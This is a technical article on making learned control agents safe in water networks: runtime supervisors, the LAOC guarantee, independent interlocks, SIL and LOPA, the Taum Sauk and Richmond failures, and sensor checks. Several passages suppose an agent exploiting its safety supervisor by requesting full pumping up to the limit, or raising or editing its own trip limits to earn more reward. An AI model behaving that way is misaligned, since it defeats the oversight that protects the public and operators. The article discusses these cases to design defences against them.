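The supervisor predicts the tank's level one step ahead from a rough water balance, using a guess at the tank's area and a constant average demand. If the predicted level is within the limits, the supervisor lets the learner's command through. Otherwise, an optimiser looks for a safe command. The 2021 version picks the safe command that is best by the learner's own cost estimate, while the later version picks one close to the learner's command. Control returns to the learner at the next step with a safe prediction, so there is no separate return threshold.

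Checking commands against average demand gives less protection than checking them against the worst case. Average demand on the tank above is 180 m³/h, and using it would raise the largest command allowed at 4.35 m from 180 to 240 m³/h. In a quiet hour, that command would raise the level to 4.65 m.

In the 2021 study's simulation, the initial policy let the tank run down, and from about day 7 to day 16 the level chattered near the lower limit while the supervisor repeatedly intervened. The learner then found a policy that held the level smoothly at the target. In the laboratory, the supervisor was less conservative, and the level eventually crossed the safety limit. The researchers concluded that their linear model did not represent the laboratory system accurately.

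For the later tests, Ledesma built a small copy of the water network at Bjerringbro, a Danish town with two pressure zones and an elevated reservoir. Air pressure in the collection tanks simulated differences in height, and controllable valves simulated customer demand. Local controllers adjusted the pumps and valves every second, while the learner and its supervisor acted every 60 seconds. The learner and supervisor received only three measurements: the flow at each of two pumping stations and the pressure that indicates the tank level.

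In the first test, which ran for about 12 hours, the model's results matched the laboratory's. During the first five hours, the supervisor often overrode the learner's commands, and the water level again oscillated rapidly at its limits. After that, most commands came from the learned policy.

The second test began with a deliberately bad model, which put the tank's area at 0.4 times its true size and average demand at half its true value. Errors that large can make the model predict a rising level when the level will actually fall. Pumping 100 m³/h into the 400 m² tank against a demand of 180 m³/h lowers the level by 20 cm in an hour, but a model with those two errors predicts a rise of 6 cm.

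To correct the model, Ledesma added a Gaussian process, a statistical method that learned the prediction errors from recent data and estimated the uncertainty of each new prediction. The supervisor then required the whole range of likely levels to stay within the limits. For the first two hours, this range was so wide that the supervisor overrode commands even when the level was far from the limits. The correction had largely settled after three or four hours. From about hour 6, the learner ran the pump and the level stayed within its limits. The supervisor intervened only to keep enough fresh water moving through the tank, because the learner's simple structure couldn't represent that goal.

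Two design choices would need to change before anyone copied this supervisor on a live network. First, when the uncertainty range is too wide to fit between the limits, the program ignores the range and uses only the central prediction. This keeps the optimisation problem solvable but removes the safety margin when the prediction is least trustworthy. Switching to a fallback controller would be safer. Second, the algorithm adds a small random signal to each command after the check, because learning requires varied data. Ledesma accepts some risk near the limits in exchange for better learning. A utility should check the final command, after any random signal has been added, and a frozen policy doesn't need the signal.

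The laboratory evidence is encouraging but limited. It shows that a supervisor can contain a bad initial policy if the supervisor's model is good enough or can quickly become good enough. But it comes from a few runs lasting hours, in which demand followed a smooth daily curve and there were no fires or burst mains.

### LAOC: safety relative to a trusted controller

*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li et al., 2025) measures safety against a controller that the operator already trusts. Its algorithm, LAOC, follows a learned controller that reduces energy use and carbon emissions, as long as the total risk stays close to what it would have been under the trusted controller.

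The setting is a building with 80 m³ of water tanks on the roof and a pump that gets one command an hour. Each hour earns penalty points for risk, which grow with the square of the distance from a target volume of 40 m³ and with the square of the pump's energy use. If $R_h$ is the total up to hour $h$ and $R_h^{\dagger}$ is the trusted controller's total under the same demand, the guarantee is

$$R_h \le (1 + \lambda)\, R_h^{\dagger} \quad \text{for every hour } h \text{ and every pattern of demand.}$$

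With $\lambda = 0.4$, LAOC's running total of points must never exceed 1.4 times the trusted controller's. A larger $\lambda$ gives the learned controller more freedom.

Yang and colleagues prove that no fixed mixture of a trusted and a learned controller, such as 80 per cent trusted and 20 per cent learned, can give this guarantee if the learned controller may be arbitrarily bad. For example, when the water in the 400 m² tank is at 4.5 m and demand is 120 m³/h, the trusted command is 120 m³/h. If the learned controller requests 300 m³/h, giving it even a 1 per cent share raises the level above the limit.

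Adjusting the mixture every hour so that the running total just stays within the bound is better, but it can leave no safe action. Suppose the trusted controller, running alone, would have collected 100 penalty points so far and brought the tank to its 40 m³ target. The mixture has collected 140 points, the most the bound allows, and the real tank holds 30 m³. In the next hour the trusted controller would add almost no points, so the allowance would hardly grow. The mixture would add 100 points whatever the pump does, because the penalty is based on the volume at the start of the hour, which is 10 m³ off target, so every pump setting would break the bound.

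LAOC avoids this by keeping points in reserve. It simulates a second tank under the trusted controller and tracks the gap between the two. Let the trusted tank be $a$ m³ from its target and the gap be $b$ m³. If LAOC copied the trusted commands from now on, both tanks would gain and lose the same water, so the gap would stay at $b$. The volume penalty for each remaining hour would be $(a + b)^2$, and for any positive $\lambda$

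$$(a + b)^2 \le (1 + \lambda)\, a^2 + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) b^2.$$

The allowance grows by $(1+\lambda)a^2$ each hour, which pays for that part. The rest has to come from points saved earlier. With $n$ hours left, LAOC therefore accepts a command only if

$$R_h + n\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) b^2 \le (1 + \lambda)\, R_h^{\dagger},$$

where $b$ is the gap that the command would produce. (The paper's general formula has extra constants for other kinds of plant.) With $\lambda = 0.4$ and ten hours left, a gap of 2 m³ ties up 140 points. With one hour left it ties up 14, so the learned controller gets more room as the day goes on. If a command fails the test, LAOC projects it to the nearest one that passes, or mixes in just enough of the trusted command. The trusted command always passes if LAOC has kept to the rule so far.

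Yang and colleagues tested LAOC in simulation on a year of demand for 20 buildings. They based that demand on two university residence halls and multiplied it by ten to represent a busy high-rise. Prices and carbon intensity came from California. The default trusted controller was online gradient descent, which adjusts its commands step by step towards lower risk without forecasting. For a harder test, they added random noise to the demand, with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of its maximum.

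| Controller | Average energy cost | Average carbon (kg) | Worst risk score | Worst score, noisy demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller | $7,344 | 17,994 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Learned controller alone | $6,169 | 16,123 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| LAOC, $\lambda = 0.4$ | $6,872 | 17,037 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| LAOC, $\lambda = 0.8$ | $6,690 | 16,526 | 3.40 | 5.68 |
| Fixed mixture, 20% learned | $7,190 | 17,668 | 2.44 | 3.32 |

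LAOC never broke its bound in the tests. The learned controller alone often broke it, as did a version trained with constrained RL, which limits risk only on average. The paper defines risk scores as ratios to the trusted controller's risk, but the trusted controller scores 2.04 instead of 1, so the table must use another reference. LAOC's scores are still below 1.4 and 1.8 times the trusted controller's, as the guarantee requires. The fixed mixture has a lower worst score than LAOC, but it used a different trusted controller, whose worst score was only 1.14.

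The guarantee limits the running total of penalty points but does not set a minimum water level. If the trusted controller collects 4,000 points in a day, $\lambda = 0.4$ allows LAOC 5,600. The extra 1,600 points equal the penalty for one hour with an empty tank. The reserve makes it harder for the tank to run that low but does not rule it out. The guarantee is also looser when the trusted controller performs badly, because that controller's penalties raise LAOC's allowance. A building that relies on its tank for firefighting would still need a hard minimum water level that overrides LAOC.

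### What every guarantee assumes

All of these methods predict what a command will do, so their guarantees hold only if the model is correct, disturbances stay within the assumed bounds and the measurements are true. The 180 m³/h limit shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails:

| Assumption | What is actually the case | Level after an hour at "180 m³/h" |
|---|---|---|
| The pump delivers what it is told | It delivers 10 per cent more | 4.55 m |
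| Demand is at least 120 m³/h | A closed valve cuts it to 60 | 4.65 m |
| The level is 4.35 m | The sensor reads 15 cm low | 4.65 m |

The supervisor can allow for small, known errors in its calculation. If the level reading may be 5 cm too low and the pump may deliver 5 per cent too much, the largest safe command at 4.35 m drops from 180 to about 152 m³/h. The method fails when errors are large. For example, a supervisor that reads a stuck sensor will approve a dangerous command every time. The supervisor therefore needs trustworthy readings and a backup hardware interlock that uses a different sensor.

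LAOC depends on the same assumptions in a less obvious way. It needs data on how much water each pump setting delivers and how much customers used in the last hour. It doesn't need a demand forecast, because demand affects the real and simulated tanks equally and cancels out of the gap between them. If the simulated tank drifts from what the trusted controller would have produced, LAOC's guarantee holds only relative to the simulation, not to the trusted controller.

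A supervisor also needs a rule for when the plant is already outside the envelope. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive safety filter fail. They add a second problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution, and use that solution to steer the plant back towards states where the filter works. The tank needs a similar fallback. At 4.9 m, stopping the pump in a quiet hour only lowers the level to 4.6 m, so no command satisfies the limit. The supervisor should then stop the pump and raise an alarm.

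### The price in lost efficiency

Safety margins reduce the storage the agent can use, so it can shift less pumping to the hours when electricity is cheap. The tank holds 1,200 m³ between 1.5 and 4.5 m. Raising the minimum level to 1.95 m to allow for the fire leaves 1,020 m³. Raising it to 2.10 m, as an hourly supervisor requires, leaves 960 m³, a fifth less than the original 1,200 m³.

Worst-case assumptions also make the supervisor cut commands that would have done no harm. If it cuts an hour's pumping from 300 m³ to 180 m³ and customers draw 240 m³ in that hour, the tank falls to 4.20 m, whereas the full 300 m³ would have brought it to 4.50 m. The utility has to pump the missing 120 m³ later, perhaps at a higher price. A reliable forecast that demand will be at least 180 m³ would raise the limit to 240 m³ and restore half of the cut, but a wrong forecast could then overfill the tank.

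In principle, a supervisor need not reduce performance below that of the best safe controller. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when a command would take the plant out of the largest safe set. Such a filter would allow every command from a controller that always keeps the plant in that set. Real supervisors fall short because nobody knows the exact set for a real network, so engineers rightly choose a smaller one.

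In LAOC's results, the learned controller alone cut energy cost by 16 per cent compared with the trusted one. With the guarantee, the saving was 6.4 per cent at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 8.9 per cent at $\lambda = 0.8$, so the guarantee gave up between about two-fifths and three-fifths of the possible saving. That loss seems reasonable for a tank that also supplies the fire hoses.

Training can recover some of the loss. An agent trained without a supervisor may keep requesting 300 m³/h and having its commands cut. *Safety Filtering While Training* keeps the filter in place during training, so that the agent learns to perform well on the system it will control, and reports better convergence as a result. But the agent may also learn to rely on the supervisor. Without a penalty for trimmed requests, it can request full pumping all night and let the supervisor hold the tank at exactly 4.5 m, where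 any error in the model or the sensor causes an overflow. Penalizing each intervention discourages this, as does training with a slightly tighter envelope than the live system uses.

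## Independent protection and safe states

A runtime supervisor often shares a level sensor and a PLC with the agent, so a single fault can cause both the supervisor and the agent to fail. A tank therefore also needs an interlock, which stops equipment at a hard limit whatever the controller commands. The simplest kind is a float switch near the top of the tank that cuts the pump's control circuit when the water lifts the float.

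### What an interlock must not share with the agent

An interlock has to keep working when the agent's equipment fails. It needs its own sensor, preferably of a different type, because two identical pressure gauges in one pipe can clog at the same time. Its logic belongs in a relay or a separate safety controller, since code in the agent's PLC stops when that PLC stops. It needs its own power supply, or it must put the system in the safe state when it loses power. It also needs its own way of stopping the flow. If the switch that feeds the pump motor has welded shut, a second "off" signal to that switch does nothing, so the interlock should open a different breaker or close a valve.

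The agent must not be able to change the limit itself. If the trip level is a number in a PLC that the agent can write to, a bug, an intruder or an optimiser that finds cheaper plans with a fuller tank could raise it. A float switch avoids this problem because nobody can change its height over a network. Where the limit has to be a number, the agent's account should have no permission to edit it, bypass it or clear a trip. In Sandy City, clearing an unrelated alarm released the block on the fluoride pump.

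An interlock can lose most of its benefit if it shares even one part with the agent. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error once in ten years, and one in five of those errors comes from a level sensor that reads low. An interlock that has its own sensor and fails one time in 100 lets through 0.001 errors a year. If it shares the agent's sensor, it misses every error that the sensor caused and lets through about 0.021 a year, roughly 20 times as many.

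### Safety integrity levels

Two international standards give engineers a common way to state how reliable such protection is. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both grade each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL), which for a function that rarely has to act depends on the average chance that it fails when needed. Wolters Kluwer (2017) dates their first editions to 1998 and 2003. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

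| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous events reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so an interlock with a SIL 2 controller and a valve that tends to stick doesn't meet SIL 2.

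How often somebody tests the chain matters as much as what it is made of. A float switch can seize and give no sign of it until the day the tank overfills. If hidden failures occur at a rate of $r$ a year and a technician tests the switch every $T$ years, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so

$$\text{chance of failing when needed} \approx \frac{rT}{2}.$$

A switch that seizes once in 50 years on average has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when it is needed if a technician tests it every year. If the technician tests it every ten years, the chance is about 1 in 10.

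This formula covers only random failures from wear. Wolters Kluwer distinguishes these from systematic failures, which come from errors in design and implementation. For example, a float mounted above the rim of the tank will fail every time, however well made it is. The standards deal with such errors through reviews, testing and control of changes, because no failure rate describes them.

### Multiplying the layers

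Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies how often something goes wrong by the chance that each protective layer fails to stop it. Fuel companies use it for tank overfilling, a hazard that water tanks share. In 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield in England and exploded. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, examines how the method has since been applied to overfilling.

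Take an agent that makes an error capable of overfilling a tank once in ten years. An operator fails to act on the alarm one time in ten, and an interlock fails one time in a hundred. These values are illustrative. The rate of harmful events is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ a year.}$$

| Case | Harmful events a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and interlock | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
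| Alarm only | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Alarm and interlock, agent errs every year | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Alarm only, agent errs every year | 0.1 | 10 years |

A utility with 50 tanks would have a harmful event every two years on average if each tank had one every 100 years, a rate that may sound acceptable for a single tank.

IEC 61511 limits how much credit a risk assessment can give the ordinary control system (PLCs and SCADA) for this protection. A protective layer inside that system can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. Kenexis, a safety engineering firm, adds in a podcast on the clause that a single scenario may count at most two items from the ordinary control system. If the agent runs on that system and causes the problem, it counts as one of the two. The other can be either the software supervisor or a SCADA alarm.

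In this example, software and alarms alone cannot bring the figure below 0.01 a year, however good the supervisor is. Adding a second computer on hot standby doesn't change this, because a spare that runs the same program will make the same mistake. Kenexis says that hot standby is not redundancy. The interlock in the example is credited with a factor of 100, so the utility would have to design and maintain it to the standard.

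The starting figure also has a limit, because IEC 61511 does not allow anyone to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in 11 years. The failure rate of the agent in the example is therefore close to the best that a utility could claim, and a newly trained agent has no record to support such a claim.

These numbers are all imprecise. For example, an operator who answers 90% of alarms at noon may answer far fewer at 3 am. Multiplying the numbers is also valid only if the layers fail independently. LOPA is still useful for comparing designs, because removing the interlock makes the result 100 times worse whatever the other values are.

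### Taum Sauk, 2005

The Taum Sauk hydropower plant in Missouri pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir and later releases it through turbines. When the reservoir's dam breached in 2005, it had no spillway and relied on sensors and automatic cut-offs alone to stop the pumps from overfilling it. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul investigated the breach for the federal energy regulator in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006). The failure did not involve an AI agent.

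A year earlier, the owner, AmerenUE, had lined the reservoir and put new pressure sensors in plastic pipes along its wall. It didn't bolt the pipes to the concrete, because bolts would have pierced the liner. The flow from the pumps probably pushed the pipes out of line, which pulled the sensors upwards. A raised sensor has less water above it, so it reads too low. On the evening of 13 December 2005, the displayed level didn't change for 12 minutes, although two pumps should have raised it by about 2 feet (0.6 m) in that time.

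By 5.15 the next morning, the display showed the water more than 3 feet (1 m) below the lowest part of the wall, but it was flowing over the top. An operator stopped the last pump just before the reading reached the level that would have shut it off automatically. The embankment gave way at about the same time, and the reservoir emptied through a state park in about 25 minutes.

The backup was a pair of probes that used a different principle, detecting water by its conductivity. The upper probe hung 4 inches (10 cm) below the top of the wall. But the wall had settled unevenly, and its lowest section was 7 or 8 inches (about 20 cm) below that probe, so water would spill there before it could trigger the backup. In tests after the accident, the probes and relays worked properly.

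Someone had also changed the program that read the probes. Originally either probe could stop the pumps, but after the change both had to stay wet for 60 seconds. If each probe independently fails one time in 100, the original arrangement fails one time in 10,000 and the altered one about one time in 50. To reduce false alarms from waves, designers can fit three probes and require any two to agree, which fails about one time in 3,300. Hendron and colleagues also found a three-month-old programming error that had disabled the backup stop for one pump, though it made no difference that night because the pump had already stopped.

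They could not find out when or why the probes had been raised. St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007) cites a Missouri Highway Patrol report that says employees raised them so that the company could fill the reservoir higher and generate as much electricity as possible. An agent rewarded for generating electricity would also gain from raising the probes, so it must have no way to do so.

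The company also had warnings. In September, staff found the water within 4 inches of the top of the wall. In October, they noticed that the pipes had moved and lowered the main cut-off by 2 feet, but left the pipes loose. According to Water Power Magazine, state utility regulators' staff called the breach "entirely avoidable" because the company had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable. On the morning before the breach, a gauge in the pipe to the turbines read 4.2 feet (1.3 m) higher than the reservoir sensors. Comparing the two readings automatically could have exposed the fault a day early.

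A spillway large enough to carry the pumps' full flow would have protected the dam without any sensor, program or power supply. An overflow pipe does the same for a water tank, though the utility has to choose where the chlorinated water goes.

### Choosing a safe state

When an interlock acts, the equipment must enter a safe state. In a factory that usually means stopping, but in a water system the safe state differs from one machine to the next.

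| Equipment | When to stop or close it | Harm from doing so at the wrong time | Safe state when control is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine doser | High chlorine, or no proven flow | Undisinfected water reaches customers | Dose in proportion to flow; if it must stop, shut the outlet soon after |
| Fluoride doser | Any fault | None in the short term | Off |
| Supply pump | Full tank or dry inlet | Low pressure; groundwater enters pipes | Local level or pressure control |
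| Sewage pump | Sump nearly empty | Sewage backs up into streets and cellars | Local float switches, with a spare pump |
| Valve that feeds an underground tank | Pumps that empty the tank have stopped | Supply ends once storage runs out | Closed |
| Aeration blower | Motor fault | Treatment bacteria run short of oxygen | Fixed moderate speed |

An interlock may need a second action to follow it. Stopping the chlorine doser is right when chlorine is too high, but water then keeps flowing through the works undosed. At Lowermoor, water spent an average of 98 minutes in the contact tank, and some would have passed through much faster. A similar works could stop the doser at once, raise an alarm, and shut its outlet after 30 minutes if nobody had restored the dose. A full treated-water reservoir would then give staff about nine hours to fix the fault before customers ran out of water.

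When the level in a sewage sump is high, the important protection is starting the spare pump. A float near the top of the sump should do this directly, without going through the agent or the main PLC. Low level is the only limit that should stop a healthy sewage pump, since running dry can destroy it.

### When the agent, the link or the power fails

Engineers use a watchdog timer to detect a frozen agent. The agent adds one to a counter each time it reads fresh data and completes a decision, and the PLC restarts the timer whenever the counter changes. If the timer runs out, the PLC stops accepting the agent's setpoints. The decision code itself has to update the counter, because a separate routine could keep counting after the decision code had hung. An agent that changes the pump only once an hour should still recheck the plant every minute or so, or its failure could go unnoticed for an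 hour.

Until the timer runs out, the PLC normally holds the last setpoint, and how long that is safe depends on the plant. In the 400 m² tank from the previous section, full pumping in a quiet hour raises the level by 0.45 m an hour. If the agent freezes when the level is 2.5 m, the tank reaches its 4.5 m limit in about four and a half hours, but from 4.35 m it takes only 20 minutes. A five-minute timer is short enough for both cases. When it runs out, the PLC should run the pump using its own simple level rules.

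The safety of chemical dosing depends on which value the PLC holds. A doser that adds 255 grams of chlorine an hour to a flow of 255 m³ an hour gives a concentration of 1 mg/L. If the flow falls to 100 m³ an hour and the doser keeps the same rate, the concentration rises to 2.55 mg/L. Holding the dose per litre prevents this rise, provided that the flow meter works.

CISA recommends a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, along with thresholds for when to do so. This fallback must not rely on a communications link that has failed. For example, a pumping station that fills a distant reservoir may receive the reservoir's level by radio, and without the signal it lacks the reading it needs to stop the pump at the right time. The Buncefield investigators dealt with the same problem in fuel pipelines. UKOPA (2025), the association of UK pipeline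 operators, reproduces their recommendation that the receiving site should be able to stop a transfer without depending on a remote party or on communications. For water, a float valve at the reservoir can do this. The valve has to close slowly to avoid a pressure surge, and the pump needs a high-pressure cut-out so that it stops once the valve is shut.

A power cut stops the pumps but leaves an ordinary motorised valve in its last position. A spring or a well-maintained battery can drive the valve to a chosen position instead.

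When power returns, all the machines may start at once. The PLC should start large pumps one at a time to limit surges in the pipes and the electricity supply. Sewage pumps should restart automatically because the station may be unstaffed, but chemical dosers should wait until flow is confirmed. Clearing an alarm should never be enough to start a machine. The agent's last setpoint may be hours old, so the PLC should discard it and stay on local control until a person returns control to the agent.

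### Richmond, 2025

At 5.45 am on 6 January 2025, a winter storm cut one of two power feeds to the water treatment plant in Richmond, Virginia. The plant was running in "winter mode", which saved money by powering both halves of the plant from one feed. A switch should have moved the load to the other feed automatically, but its coil had burned out. The plant had no power for about 80 minutes. As at Taum Sauk, no AI agent was involved.

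SEH's *Richmond Water Crisis Root Cause Analysis* (2025), written by an engineering firm for the state's drinking-water office, explains how that became a shortage lasting days. Filtered water ran by gravity into an underground tank, and electric pumps lifted it out. The outage stopped the pumps but not the gravity flow. The tank had no overflow pipe, so the surplus flooded the rooms holding the pumps and their electrical gear. SEH estimates that water reaches those rooms in less than three minutes at normal flow. Ten minutes after the power failed, the water in the basement was 6 feet (1.8 m) deep.

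The control system was designed to shut the filter outlet valves on battery power if the main power failed. The valves needed more than a minute to close, but the batteries were past their useful life and failed almost at once. The same battery units powered the PLCs that commanded the valves and reported their positions, so operators could not see that the valves were still open. Closing them by hand meant going to the lowest level of the building, which floods first.

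SEH's account lists four defences between a lost feed and a flooded basement. If each had independently failed one time in ten, all four would have failed together one time in 10,000. In fact two of them could never have worked in time:

| Defence | Why it didn't prevent the flood |
|---|---|
| Automatic switch to the second feed | Burned-out coil |
| Generators | Manual start took 15 to 45 minutes; no electrician on site |
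| Battery-powered valves | Batteries failed before the valves could close |
| Portable pumps | Could remove about 4 per cent of the incoming flow |

The valves had probably stopped protecting the plant some time earlier, which would have left it relying on a single switch. The flood checklist, which staff followed exactly, included pumping out the basement but not checking the valves.

Water pressure across the city fell below safe levels. The boil-water notice covered about 230,000 residents, according to WSLS's *‘Completely avoidable’* (2025), and stayed in force until 11 January. The summary of SEH's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025) attributes the crisis to a lack of testing of the battery system and of the failsafe as a whole. The City of Richmond's review also found inadequate staffing and training, and a lack of written procedures.

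Earlier maintenance records contained signs of a battery problem. The backup supply failed in May 2021 and again in May 2022, when water submerged equipment in part of the basement. A technician wrote in 2022 that the unit was overloaded and unreliable, but SEH found no follow-up in the work-order system. The utility replaced batteries when a built-in monitor reported them as bad, whereas manufacturers recommend testing critical units every six months.

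Better software would not have closed those valves, and an agent on the same power supply would have failed along with the PLCs. SEH still recommends more automation, including generators that connect automatically and valves that all close on loss of power, even during filter cleaning. The risk calculation should count an automatic failsafe only if someone regularly tests it by cutting the power and checking that the valves close.

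### Utilities that lack these layers

Many small utilities have one PLC, one level sensor and one person on call. If that person misses half of the night-time alarms and there is no interlock, an agent that makes a dangerous error once in ten years causes harm about once in 20 years. An agent that makes one every year causes harm about once in two years.

An agent should not command equipment at a site until each serious hazard there has an independent limit. Until then, it can still advise operators if someone has time to check the advice. CISA tells operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need and whether they have the capacity to maintain an AI system. For a village with two pumps, a timer that runs them when electricity is cheap may save most of the money an agent would.

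These stations already run on simple rules without interlocks, and people make mistakes too. An agent that made fewer mistakes than the present arrangement could therefore make the village safer even with no new hardware, but a small utility is unlikely to have the evidence to show that its agent makes fewer. The missing interlock is also a hazard under the existing rules, so the agent isn't the only reason to install one.

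Richmond had 31 maintenance posts, five of them vacant, and still let its batteries wear out. A utility with one technician should therefore prefer protection that needs little attention. An overflow pipe has no electronics. A float switch wired to the pump needs a test once a year, and a relay that lets the doser run only when the water pump runs is nearly as simple. (It should sense actual flow where possible, since a pump can run without moving water.)

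Disinfection is harder to protect this way, because detecting low chlorine requires an analyser that somebody has to clean and calibrate. Once the float switch and overflow are in place, a small utility could reasonably let an agent decide when to fill a tank, between fixed start and stop levels in the local PLC. The utility should keep chlorine dosing at a fixed ratio to flow until it can maintain a second analyser and an automatic shut-off.

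## Measurements the agent can rely on

The agent and its supervisor both act on the level sensor's reading until a float switch near the rim stops the pump. Suppose the sensor on the 400 m² tank sticks at 3.0 m while the agent pumps in 300 m³/h and customers draw 120 m³/h. The supervisor allows full pumping at any reading up to 4.05 m, so it keeps approving the command. The water reaches its 4.5 m limit after three hours and 20 minutes, while the screen still shows 3.0 m.

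### Why water is hard to measure

Most of a water network has no instruments. Tian and colleagues call the shortage of monitoring one of the most pressing problems in sewer control, and say that budgets and upkeep rule out large sensor networks. If a district has only one pressure gauge, the agent can't check its readings against another gauge in the district.

The instruments also work in conditions that degrade them. Grease and slime coat probes in sewage, and scale builds up in chlorine analysers. The resulting error can grow so slowly that no single day's reading looks wrong, and automatic control hides it further. If an analyser has come to read 20 per cent low, a controller with a target of 1.0 mg/L adds chlorine until the display shows 1.0, when the water contains 1.25 mg/L. The trend on the operator's screen stays flat, but the plant is using a quarter more chlorine than before to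 hold the same reading, so the dose per litre needs its own alarm.

Laboratory tests are more trustworthy but slow. Latifi and colleagues describe them as still essential for assessing water quality. A standard test for *E. coli* needs about a day for the bacteria to grow, far too long for an agent that acts every five minutes. Laboratory results are therefore better for checking the online sensors than for controlling the plant. The comparison has to use the sensor's reading from when the sample was taken, not from when the result arrived.

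Whether a reading is normal also depends on the plant's operating mode. Zero flow through a filter indicates a fault during normal running but is expected while the filter is out of service. Liu surveyed the sensors on a small treatment plant in its different operating modes before choosing tasks for reinforcement learning.

### Range, rate and freshness

The simplest checks use one sensor at a time. A range check rejects values that the instrument or the plant cannot produce, such as a level of minus 2 m. Many industrial sensors send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a broken wire, which carries no current, can't be mistaken for an empty tank.

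A rate check rejects changes that are too fast. The level in the example tank rises 0.45 m an hour with the pump at full speed and demand at its lowest, so a jump of 0.5 m in one minute must be a signal fault. A second check flags a reading that never changes. At Taum Sauk, the displayed level stayed the same while two pumps were filling the reservoir.

Each reading also needs a time stamp, because old data can look normal. Tian's sewer agent reuses its last recommendation when no new monitoring data arrives, which saves computation and reduces wear on the pumps. But in a storm, the lack of new data may mean a communications link has failed. A controller should therefore distinguish missing data from unchanged readings.

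Range and rate-of-change checks can also reject correct readings. A burst main may empty a tank faster than the rate limit allows, and a chemical spill can push pH outside its normal range. A program that silently replaces such readings with the last good value would hide the accident. The program should instead stop using the reading for control and raise an alarm.

### Voting

None of these checks catches a wrong value that looks plausible, so the utility needs a second measurement to compare it with. If two level sensors disagree, the readings alone don't show which is right, but the supervisor can use the higher one when checking for overflow and the lower one when checking for emptying. If two chlorine sensors disagree, neither reading is the cautious choice, because trusting the higher one risks too little disinfectant and trusting the lower one risks too much.

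With three sensors, the controller can take the middle value. If they read 3.02, 3.05 and 4.40 m, the middle value is 3.05 m, while the average is 3.49 m. One bad sensor can't move the middle value outside the range of the two good readings.

For a shutdown, the equivalent is two-out-of-three voting, in which the pump stops when any two sensors report a high level. Suppose each sensor misses a real high level one time in 100 and reports a false one equally often:

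| Pump stops on a signal from | Misses a real high level | Stops for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Both of two | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three | About 1 in 3,300 | About 1 in 3,300 |

False stops matter because they can cut off supply, and because staff who have seen several are tempted to bypass the sensors.

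The figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If one failure in ten affects all three at once, two-out-of-three voting misses a real high level about one time in 800, and adding more identical sensors brings almost no benefit. Two instruments that work on different principles may be more reliable than three of the same model.

### The mass-balance check

A utility with one level sensor can often check it against its flow meters. If 200 m³/h flows into the tank and 180 flows out, the level should rise by

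$$\frac{200 - 180}{400} = 0.05 \text{ m an hour.}$$

A stuck sensor shows no change. The program adds up the difference between the expected and measured rise and sounds an alarm when the total reaches 0.2 m, which takes four hours.

The alarm takes four hours to sound during the slower rise, but it sounds sooner when the water rises faster. In the opening example, the level rises 0.45 m an hour, so the alarm sounds after 27 minutes, with the water at 3.2 m. In both cases the true level is 0.2 m away from the reading by then, so the operating envelope has to be 0.2 m smaller. If a sensor stuck at a true level of 4.35 m during the slower rise, the water would reach 4.5 m in three hours, an hour before the alarm. Lowering the supervisor's ceiling by 0.2 m allows for this delay and cuts the largest command at a reading of 4.35 m from 180 to 100 m³/h.

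The check can't detect a stuck sensor when inflow equals outflow, though the fault does little harm until the flows change. A mismatch also doesn't identify its cause, which could be the level sensor, either flow meter, or a leak of 20 m³/h. The operator has to find out which, and the agent should not assume the most convenient answer.

### Late detection or false alarms

Flow meters have errors too. If the inflow meter reads 2 per cent high at 200 m³/h, the program expects an extra 4 m³ every hour, or 1 cm of level. A healthy tank would then set off the alarm every 20 hours. The usual remedy is to subtract an allowance $k$ each hour:

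$$S_{t+1} = \max(0,\; S_t + m_t - k)$$

Here $m_t$ is the hour's mismatch and $S_t$ is the running total. A second total, with the sign of $m_t$ reversed, covers errors in the other direction. With $k$ at 1 cm, the stuck sensor takes five hours to set off the alarm instead of four.

The table compares this method with alarms that check each hour separately. It assumes that random flow-meter errors put each hourly comparison off by about 2 cm (one standard deviation), that the meters have no constant error, and that the fault adds 5 cm an hour.

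| Alarm when the mismatch reaches | False alarms per tank | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm in one hour | About one a day | 1.4 hours |
| 6 cm in one hour | One every 15 days | 3.2 hours |
| 8 cm in one hour | One every 22 months | 15 hours |
| 20 cm in total, after the allowance | One in about 8 years | 5 to 6 hours |

Adding up errors over time works better than waiting for a single large one, because random errors partly cancel while those from a real fault accumulate. But if the meter also reads 2 per cent high, that constant error uses up the whole allowance, and false alarms occur about every five days. Calibrating the flow meter would then help more than adjusting the threshold.

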